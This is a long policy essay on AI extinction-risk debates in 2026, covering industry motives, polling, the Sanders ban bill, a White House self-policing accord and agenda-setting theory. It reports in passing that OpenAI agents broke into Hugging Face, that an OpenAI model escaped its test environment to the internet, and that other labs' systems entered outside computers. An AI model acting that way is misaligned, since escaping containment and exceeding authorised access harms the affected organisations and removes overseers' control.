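At a US Senate forum in late 2023, Senator Chuck Schumer asked everyone present for their "p(doom)", researchers' slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. The answers ranged from 0 to 90%. In *The AI Con*, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna call the language of p(doom) "a ruse" that keeps people in awe of the companies and distracts them from daily harms. Their example of such a harm is the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his daughters in 2020 because a facial recognition search had wrongly matched him to a thief.

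The mechanism is plausible. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) points out that, besides gaining investment and influence, companies can seem to call for regulation while keeping their "lesser" products out of it. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that the government license the developers of advanced AI. The Conversation's *No, AI probably won't kill us all* quotes Emad Mostaque, who ran a smaller rival, calling licences "a kinda moat", or barrier against competitors. Mostaque signed the superintelligence statement two years later. Musk had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, in the same month he signed the letter asking others to pause.

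Musk has been accused of using fear to win the AI race. An early defence was that he had given $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before anyone made the accusation, and *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) concludes that the accusation therefore "falls flat". The gift suggests that he was worried at the time, but it doesn't fully answer the accusation, because a person can be worried and also want to win.

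Better evidence comes from people who had little to gain. Decades before there was an AI industry to promote, Turing and Wiener warned that machines might take control, so the idea did not start as marketing. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he believed this would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. After a public outcry, OpenAI let former employees keep their shares. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

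Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. He was still working at the company, which was weeks away from first selling shares to the public in an initial public offering (IPO). Some people called his post a disastrous blunder, and others called it calculated fear marketing. If the post can be read either way, it is not a good test of the theory that such warnings are marketing.

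The essay *AI CEOs are not saying it's dangerous just to hype their…* argues that if talk of doom sold products, every laboratory would do it, yet Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI don't. This argument is not very convincing. Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, so xAI hardly belongs on the list, and Meta's chief AI officer issued his own warning in November 2026. Rival firms also don't need the same sales pitch, just as one carmaker can advertise safety while another advertises speed.

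Anthropic's IPO offers a different kind of test, because a prospectus is written for people deciding whether to invest. Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) describes a September version with roughly 80 pages on risks and 48 on the business. In the public October filing, risks took up 93 of 335 pages, or 28%, compared with about 15% in the prospectus of Musk's SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Few companies, if any, had previously told investors that their kind of product might threaten humanity.

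American companies must disclose serious risks, and investors can sue over omissions, so lawyers tend to include everything. Anthropic also listed losing key staff and local opposition to data centres, so this disclosure shouldn't be read as a confession. It would also be an odd advertisement, because a company that expected fear of AI to sell shares would have emphasised the danger here. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading by the blogger thezvi, found that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and played the danger down, as though Anthropic wanted to look as much as possible like a normal company.

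Anthropic does market its own caution. It courts business customers as the responsible AI company, and that pitch works only if customers think there is something to be careful about. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), so the warnings evidently didn't deter investors. They may not have attracted any either, since revenue of $16.8 billion in a single quarter is reason enough to buy shares.

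Kayser-Bril compares the AI industry with tobacco companies, which fought regulation for decades by insisting that the evidence of harm was too weak. He thinks AI executives are using a radically new strategy, which is to exaggerate future dangers. A simpler explanation is that many of them give these warnings sincerely, not as a strategy. On the evidence so far, some companies profit from warnings that their staff mostly believe.

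### Who pays for reassurance

People who want fewer rules also accuse companies of promoting fear for their own gain. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators. Bender and Hanna share his suspicion but want more rules.

The investor Marc Andreessen made this argument in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* by drawing a comparison with Prohibition. Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported it because they sold illegal whisky. Andreessen thought AI likewise had sincere campaigners and executives who hoped for protection from competitors. His own firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI start-ups, which would benefit from lighter rules. Jensen Huang, who called Hinton's estimate unscientific, sells chips and would sell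 fewer if AI development slowed. Their reassurances are therefore also suspect by the test that people apply to Altman and Amodei.

Reassurance has had more money behind it. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political committee that started with more than $100 million in commitments. It opposes separate state AI laws and supports candidates who want a single national framework. Brockman, who gave as an individual, was paying to defeat politicians who wanted to regulate AI, although OpenAI's other best-known leader had signed a warning about extinction. An allied group announced a $10 million advertising campaign that November. Meta set up its own committees and ran advertisements about the jobs a data centre had brought to Altoona, Iowa, which address the local question rather than the one about control.

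Some of the political advertising did not mention AI. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law on AI safety. One advertisement attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a company whose software immigration agents use. Voters could not tell from the advertisement that its funders had paid for it because of AI.

Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards (not the London polling firm). The Future of Life Institute started a "multimillion dollar" campaign for regulation the same month. These are also interested parties. A company that already tests its models carefully loses less than its rivals when the law requires testing.

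### The argument from China

The most common argument for speed is that if American companies slow down, China will get ahead. This argument is convenient for anyone who sells AI, but people with no such interest also make it. When the 2023 letter appeared, the philosopher Andrew Sepielli worried in a comment on Daily Nous that only careful developers would pause, letting careless ones get ahead. He added that he didn't know much about the issue and would welcome an answer.

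Part of the answer is that the letter asked for a pause by everyone. Getting everyone to agree is the hard part, though, and if only one side slows down, a good deal depends on the numbers. Say that a country that hurries and gets to superintelligence first runs a 10% risk of catastrophe, that care would cut this to 4%, and that a rival who gets there first runs a 12% risk. Slowing down raises the rival's chance of being first from 20% to 50%. These figures are invented, but the sums are:

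hurry: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 12% = 10.4%

slow down: 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 12% = 8%

Slowing down is safer here, even though the rival often wins. If care cut the risk only to 9%, the overall risk from slowing down would be 10.5%, and hurrying would be very slightly safer. So competition can be a reason against delay, but it isn't enough to rule out delay without an estimate of how much safety the extra time would add. Someone who also dreads living under Chinese power would consider losing even worse. Someone who thinks that any builder of superintelligence, in Beijing or California, will lose control of it would see little point in winning.

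Companies that warn about AI apply the same reasoning to one another. In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development, but thezvi concludes from the company's prospectus that Anthropic won't slow down alone.

### Funding for campaigns, research and news

Reporters often called the 2023 letter "Musk-backed", and the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute. PC Gamer puts the foundation's 2021 contribution at about $4.2 million. That was less than 1% of the roughly $665 million in cryptocurrency that the institute received the same year from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network.

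Researchers who study AI's present harms also have donors, but they receive smaller donations. Gebru's institute started in 2021 with $3.7 million from foundations including Ford and MacArthur. Open Philanthropy's $336 million for AI safety research is about 90 times as much. People on both sides also sell books. Soares and Yudkowsky wrote one about extinction, and Bender and Hanna wrote one about hype.

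Some news outlets or their owners also receive money from organisations they cover. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* discloses that the Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, is a donor to Transformer's publisher. OpenAI pays Axel Springer, the owner of Politico, for the use of its journalism, and agreed in January 2025 to fund Axios newsrooms in four American cities. Neither arrangement shows that a reporter changed a story. Outlets can also profit from frightening stories without a donor, because people click on them. Disclosure at least lets readers look for a slant, but few people reading a headline on a phone will see it.

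### What a motive can settle

A motive matters when all a listener has is somebody's word. How far the word should change the listener's mind depends on a ratio:

chance the speaker would say it if it were true ÷ chance the speaker would say it if it were false

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a system is dangerous. A company would issue a warning 90% of the time if the system were dangerous and 80% of the time if it weren't, because warnings are good for business. Since the warning is only slightly more likely if the system is dangerous, it should raise the listener's estimate to only about 22%. An engineer would resign in protest 5% of the time if the system were dangerous and 1% of the time if it weren't. Since the resignation is five times as likely if the system is dangerous, it should raise the estimate from 20% to about 56%.

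When a speaker has a strong motive to make a claim, their testimony is almost no evidence for it, but it isn't evidence against it either. It would be a mistake to conclude from the company's warning that the system is safe. A single engineer's resignation from a large firm is much weaker evidence than the 56% figure suggests, unless the engineer brings documents. In a company with 2,000 engineers, about 20 would resign even if the system were harmless, and newspapers don't interview those who stay.

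Documents, experiments and arguments don't depend on the speaker in this way. Bender and Hanna earn money from their book, but that doesn't change the fact that Detroit police arrested the wrong man. OpenAI may benefit from seeming to own frightening technology, but Hugging Face detected the break-in before it knew whose agents were responsible. Sepielli's worry about careless rivals is no more or less justified when an investor repeats it.

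### Whom the public believes

Most Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 3% said they had a lot of trust in them, 21% had some, 29% had not so much, and 45% had none at all.

The same poll found 73% concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, which is what several of those leaders had been telling them. Since 74% had little or no trust in the leaders, at least

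73 + 74 − 100 = 47%

were worried about extinction and distrusted the people best known for warning of it. Many of them must have got the worry from somewhere else, or else believed the warning and thought worse of the person giving it. That second reaction is reasonable, since the person giving the warning is also building the technology.

Quinnipiac didn't ask about scientists, campaigners, clergy or journalists, so its poll can't show whom people trust instead. People in the Bryson Gillette survey wanted scientists and regulators to make the decisions, but that isn't quite the same as believing what they say. The focus groups that heard about OpenAI's escaped agents suggest that an incident may persuade people whom no executive could. The high support for independent safety standards is what one would expect if people don't trust companies' claims about AI, whether the companies call it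 dangerous or safe.

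## How public worry reaches the political agenda

A person can be afraid of AI, distrust the executives who warn about it, and still vote on the price of groceries. When the magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered American voters in late May and early June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named it as one of their two top issues. Jain reports that a quarter of all voters expected extinction without ranking AI that highly, so only about 2% did both. The share who ranked AI in their top two was therefore:

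among voters who thought extinction likely: 2 / 27 = 7%

among all other voters: (6 − 2) / (100 − 27) = 5%

The published figures are rounded, so the two groups may not differ. Most of the people who ranked AI near the top must have had some other reason, perhaps their jobs.

The poll's headline, that these voters "don't care", is unfair to someone who could pick only two issues and picked the rent and a war. Others may think that Congress couldn't prevent extinction anyway. In Wlezien's terms, they see a large distance between what they want and what they are getting, but give it little weight. Jain thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until it affects their own lives, and that opinion could then move fast. He compares this with abortion, where polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022 didn't show how badly the ruling would hurt Republicans.

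In polls nearer the midterm elections of 3 November, the share of respondents who treated AI as an important issue ranged from under 4% to over half, depending mostly on how far the question made them choose between issues. Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026), in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, asked voters in July to name the one issue they most wanted candidates to talk about. The economy came first with 29%, and AI fell below the 4% needed to appear in the published list. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), published in October, voters rated 16 issues one at a time, and 44% called AI very important to their vote.

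The 44% is below the average of 51% for the 16 issues, and AI ranked eleventh. The average voter called about eight of the issues very important. Similarly, National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war* reports on an AP-NORC poll, published shortly before the election, in which about four in ten voters wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for Congress. Twice as many said the same about living costs.

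The highest figure comes from the exit polls, in which more than half of voters called AI data centres a major factor in their vote, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). But about nine in ten said the same of government corruption, and when voters had to pick one issue from a list, they most often chose the economy, followed by the state of democracy (CBS News, 2026). These questions differ too much to show whether the events of September made AI more important to voters.

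Congressional staff judged voters' priorities fairly accurately. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of senior staffers, 93% thought the cost of living would be among voters' top three issues, and 6% thought AI or data centres would. Five months later, AI had the attention of the president, the Speaker of the House and much of the Senate, so something other than voters' priorities must have helped to put it on the agenda.

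### How a subject gets onto the agenda

The political scientist John Kingdon wanted to know why officials suddenly take up a subject they have ignored for years. His book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) draws on 247 interviews with congressional staff, civil servants, lobbyists, researchers and others who worked on health or transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s.

Kingdon described three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, people decide that the government ought to fix a condition they have been living with. A disaster or a steadily worsening statistic can prompt this. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals, often long before anybody wants them, and discard those that are impractical, too expensive or unacceptable to the people who would have to vote for them. The politics stream consists of elections, the national mood and pressure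 from organised groups.

A disaster or a change of government sometimes opens what Kingdon called a policy window. Someone with a proposal ready, whom he called a policy entrepreneur, then presents it as the solution to the problem people are talking about. If nobody does this quickly, attention moves elsewhere and the window closes.

Kingdon also distinguished the agenda, the subjects that officials are taking seriously, from the alternatives, the proposals they choose between. He thought public opinion could help put a subject on the agenda but had much less influence on the alternatives. That is plausible for AI, since millions of people want somebody to keep it under control but few have a view on whether an auditor should report to a company's board or to a government department.

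### From Bletchley Park to Paris

In November 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The declaration mentioned both misuse and problems of control. In a London speech the same day, Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, asked whether it wasn't existential for an old man to lose his health care because of a faulty algorithm. Governments disagreed about which problem to discuss even when official interest in catastrophe was at its height.

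A second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, gave innovation and inclusion the same prominence as safety. France called the next one, held in Paris in February 2025, the AI Action Summit, and President Macron used it to promote about €109 billion of investment in French AI. US Vice President JD Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. China and about 60 others signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain declined to. A few days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

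Pew's yearly measure of American concern about AI barely changed between 2023 and 2025, so public opinion can't explain why American officials stopped talking about safety. A change of government explains it better. Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden three weeks before the Paris summit, and Keir Starmer had replaced Sunak the previous summer. Governments had also begun to see AI as a source of growth they might miss. In Kingdon's terms, the politics had changed much more than the problem had.

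### September 2026

The problem changed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That same month, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (AFP, *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree*, 2026).

On 3 September, before the resignations that made the headlines, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders's office justified the bill by citing incidents in which systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had got into other organisations' computers. NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill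 Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026) quotes his argument that society should not let companies continue if their own leaders admit they are losing control.

On stage with Geoffrey Hinton at Georgetown University in November 2025, Sanders set aside the question of whether AI is good or bad and said the struggle was over "who controls it and who benefits from it", as The Georgetown Voice's *Do you think that is what Mr. Musk and Mr. Bezos had* (2025) reports. His main worry then was what billionaires would do with AI that worked as intended. By September 2026 he was also warning that AI might not do what the billionaires wanted, and the bill's title, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, reflects this newer worry.

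On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. According to AFP, he said that AI's developers sincerely think it may wipe out humanity before the end of the decade. He saw the race between companies as the problem. That Friday, Joe Benton, a safety researcher, published his reasons for leaving Anthropic. He had left two weeks earlier (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*), so the news made the departures look more sudden than they were. Benton described colleagues who felt trapped because less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped.

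Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay the next day calling on the industry to slow down. He defined the problem as one of timing, because AI's abilities were growing faster than the means of keeping it safe. The Associated Press's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) gives his estimate that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

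His plan had three parts. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, including a desk, a badge and a laptop, and Anthropic would do this whatever its rivals did. The US government might issue waivers so that AI companies could agree on safety standards without breaking competition law. Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, so that Chinese companies didn't speed up while American ones held back. Sam Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed with him.

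On Monday 14 September share prices of AI companies fell, and Trump responded by calling AI risks a "hoax", as reported in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He alleged a conspiracy against AI and data centres and said only China was happy about it. The Journal's *Trump dismisses AI fears as a ‘hoax’* quotes him as saying that the only "guardrails" AI needed were "a strong and smart (High IQ!) president". He thus rejected the fear of losing control while presenting himself as the person to be in control. Later that day he telephoned Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, to tell him that the robots would not be taking over, according to Financial Express' *Fear plays into China’s hands* (2026).

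In a post quoted by The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*, Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Vance told reporters that the companies' requests felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". These suspicions don't fit together well, since Trump thought the rules would ruin the companies and Vance suspected the rules would help them. Industries do sometimes ask for rules, as Mark Zuckerberg did when he called for new internet regulation in 2019, but the regulation he called for would not have bankrupted Facebook.

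The next day Sanders and Steve Bannon spoke one after the other to nearly 300 people at the Pro-Human Assembly, which the Future of Life Institute had organised in a Washington ballroom. The two men agreed on little beyond their dislike of the industry's leaders, though newspapers enjoyed reporting their alliance. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports that Sanders blamed executives who put profit first, and hoped that Trump and Xi Jinping would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI. Bannon, who said "We're not doomers," wanted to stop sending chips and knowledge to China and to remove all Chinese nationals from American laboratories. His proposals would be hard to combine with a treaty, which needs China's cooperation.

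Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, the United States would lose the race to China, which he called a threat to every American. He supported guardrails but thought companies should police themselves.

The Politico, CBS and Reuters pollsters had finished interviewing by the time Sanders and Casar released the full text of their bill on 23 September. The bill set prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations and would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, whose approval advanced systems would need. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, but noted that possible 2028 presidential candidates were hurrying to publish their own AI plans.

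### The accord

On 29 September, the day he signed the order renaming AI, Trump had lunch with technology executives at the White House and signed an accord with six of them: Amodei, Huang, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* describes the meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI. Two weeks earlier, Trump had called the worst of those fears a hoax.

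Israel National News' *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump* reports that the companies promised to set up internal controls, have their own team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor, and appoint a board committee to act on the auditor's findings. The accord states that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time. The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* describes the document as two pages long and thin on details. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people might oversee the effort, but he did not say what the committee could do to a company that broke its promises.

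OpenAI had stopped training and testing its most advanced models a few days earlier, because one of them had escaped from its test environment and reached the open internet. Trump took the recent incidents as support for his view that the industry could oversee itself. OpenAI did stop voluntarily, which counts in favour of that view. But it had already strengthened its safeguards after the July break-in, and they failed again within about two months.

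Kingdon's account explains fairly well why the result in September was an accord instead of a ban. The break-in had turned a condition into a problem, at least for politicians. Most people in Engagious's August focus groups hadn't heard of the break-in, yet both Sanders and Amodei based their case on it. An event that most voters haven't noticed can therefore open a policy window.

Many proposals were also ready. Campaigners had asked for a pause in 2023 and a prohibition in 2025, and Sanders and Casar put both into one bill. In June Trump had signed an order under which developers could voluntarily share models with the government before release, and early in September ten House members from both parties had asked their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills, as ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* notes. Companies were already taking some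 of the steps in the accord, or had promised to.

The accord was then the easiest option politically. A ban needed both houses of Congress and the signature of a president who thought the danger was invented. The accord needed no vote, required little of its signatories and gave Republicans something to show voters five weeks before an election. Daniller and colleagues found that 51% of Americans agreed with neither party on AI, far more than on any of the other 11 issues in the survey, so either party could win votes by seeming to have an answer.

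The account fits almost too easily, because if Congress had passed the ban, one could have said just as confidently that the streams had met. Predicting which proposal will succeed would be a better test. The election has provided an opportunity to do this by giving Democrats control of Congress while leaving the same president in the White House.

### Human control in London and Beijing

Politicians elsewhere had also returned to the subject of control. On 30 November, in a UK Prime Minister's Office statement titled *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might be close to improving itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent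 checks and beneficial use.

A parliamentary committee had asked in September for a British law on AI. Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). One argument for that order is that a British law can't stop a laboratory in California. But it also lets the government take a firm position on human control for a year or more without requiring anything of companies in Britain.

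In the same month, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

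The essay and Burnham's statement describe much the same danger for different readers. Burnham was addressing other governments and British voters, while party officials read *Qiushi* to learn what the leadership takes seriously. The essay is unlikely to be a response to popular alarm, because Chinese leaders don't face elections and the Chinese public is among the most favourable to AI in the surveys described earlier. Its warnings resemble those of researchers. "Human control" may also mean different things in the two countries. In China, the party expects to supervise everything else and will presumably want to control AI too.

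The essay weakens one argument from September. Trump had said Xi Jinping was going to do "absolutely nothing" to stand in AI's way, and Johnson's case against regulation relied on China racing ahead. But on 3 November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The announcement and the essay don't show that China would slow down, but they do show that people in Beijing can raise the subject, which Amodei's proposal for talks requires.

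### Did public opinion drive policy?

In September 2026, the public was worried about AI and politicians were acting on AI, and the two could be connected in several ways. Politicians may have acted because voters were worried. Politicians may have decided what to do for their own reasons and then cited the polls. Or voters may have picked up their opinions from the politicians and executives they heard arguing.

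If public opinion caused the change in policy, it should have changed first, or politicians should at least have learned something new about it. On the question of control, there is little sign of either. Pew's measure of concern had been flat since 2023, and Quinnipiac's measure of harm hardly moved between March and September. A level of worry that was the same in 2025 can't by itself explain why politicians acted in 2026. Sanders announced his bill ten days before Politico's pollsters began interviewing. On 14 September, while those interviews were still under way, Johnson told reporters to expect a meeting between Trump and AI executives.

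Politicians have other ways of finding out what people think, including private polls and angry telephone calls. An approaching election can also make them respond to a worry that has existed for years. So opinion may well have helped bring about the accord, but it seems to have had much less influence on its contents. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. The accord provides for an outside auditor, but it lets the companies choose the auditor and doesn't oblige them to slow down.

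Some evidence suggests that voters follow leaders. The political scientist John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that people largely take their views from politicians they trust, so when party leaders divide, their voters do too, especially those who follow politics closely. The Rutgers surveys fit this argument. Between late 2024 and the summer of 2026, confidence in AI rose among Republicans and fell among Democrats as Trump returned to office and embraced the AI industry. By October, Pew Research Center found, 54% of voters who backed Democratic candidates called AI very important to their vote, compared with 34% of those who backed Republicans. But Democrats might also have noticed the industry's ties to Trump for themselves, without prompting from their leaders.

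Opposition to local data centres, by contrast, had already risen sharply by July, when Annenberg finished its second round of interviews, well before the September argument. Trump promoted data centres all year and claimed that their opponents were "backwards and poor", yet Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey in which 52% of Republicans opposed having one built in their community. That figure should have been much lower if voters simply followed their leaders.

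Politicians responded to this opposition. Many Republican candidates distanced themselves from unrestricted construction, and in mid-September the Republican House scheduled a vote on a bill to protect households from higher electricity bills caused by data centres. In November voters made policy directly by approving 40 of 41 ballot measures that limited construction. The Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, points out in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) that 21 of the 40 successful measures were in Ohio and that the 40 ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. The results are therefore not independent evidence of the same opposition across the country.

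Democrats have since claimed a much broader mandate. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Casar calling the results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". He had sponsored a ban on superintelligence two months before voting began, so he can't have got the idea from the election.

It is also uncertain how many votes the issue changed. In the August survey, opponents of data centres favoured Democratic candidates for the House by 48% to 25%, and a link remained after adjusting for party, ideology and demographics. But people who dislike Trump may oppose data centres because he promotes them, and the survey can't rule that out. According to the exit polls, only 38% of voters approved of Trump, and many more felt poorer than felt richer. Most Republican voters opposed a data centre near them but still voted Republican.

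Researchers could get better evidence by asking the same people the same question about control every few weeks and recording what they had heard in between. If public opinion leads politicians, it should shift before they do. If people follow their party's leaders, the most attentive supporters of each party should shift first, in opposite directions. Researchers could also compare members of Congress from the same party to see whether those with more worried voters are more likely to support a costly bill. To show that politicians were using polls as a justification, researchers would need the dates on drafts and private polling memos, which usually aren't released until the people involved have retired. Repeating the survey of congressional staff would be easier. If the share who expected AI or data centres to matter to voters rose sharply from 6% after September, that would at least show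 that politicians believed they were under pressure.

### What the control question favours

Most of the main participants in September argued about whether AI could be controlled. If it can be, with some effort, the natural remedies are audits, monitoring and a committee. If it can't be controlled yet, the remedy is a pause, and if it never can be, a ban. The accord and the Sanders bill are therefore rival answers to the same question, although the accord requires almost nothing of the companies and the bill could send their executives to prison.

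The question is much less useful to the applicant whom the landlord's agent turned down. The accord's internal controls could all work, and the auditor could confirm it, without anyone telling her that a machine made the decision. She would do better if politicians were asking who is responsible when AI treats somebody unfairly, because the usual remedies for that are a right of appeal and a right to sue. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center responded to the accord by calling for "robust legal liability", which might help her.

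A remedy that makes sense for one problem can do nothing for another, or make it worse. Amodei's proposed competition waivers are a sensible way to slow a race, since companies can't agree to slow down together if they aren't allowed to talk to one another. But the waivers would also let the industry's largest firms coordinate, which competition law exists to prevent, and that would trouble anyone who shares Sanders's 2025 worry about who controls AI and who benefits. Bannon's plan to expel Chinese researchers might make it harder to steal American technology, but it would have done nothing about the agents that escaped from OpenAI.

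The control question also requires lawmakers to define the AI that nobody can control, which is difficult. A summary of the Sanders bill defines superintelligence as including systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains". On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and Brockman said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI about as capable as people at most mental work. If he was right, the ban could already cover a product on sale, even though researchers would not call that product superintelligence.

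The voters who blocked data centres were mostly concerned about something other than whether AI is evil or can be controlled. When opponents explained their reasons in their own words in the August survey, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their utility bills, while 13% expressed a general distrust of AI and its industry. Construction limits might still slow AI down by making computing power scarcer, though companies can also build elsewhere, as Google is doing with a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia. A developer who paid for a town's new power lines and used no drinking water could satisfy many of these opponents, but not those who fear what AI will do.
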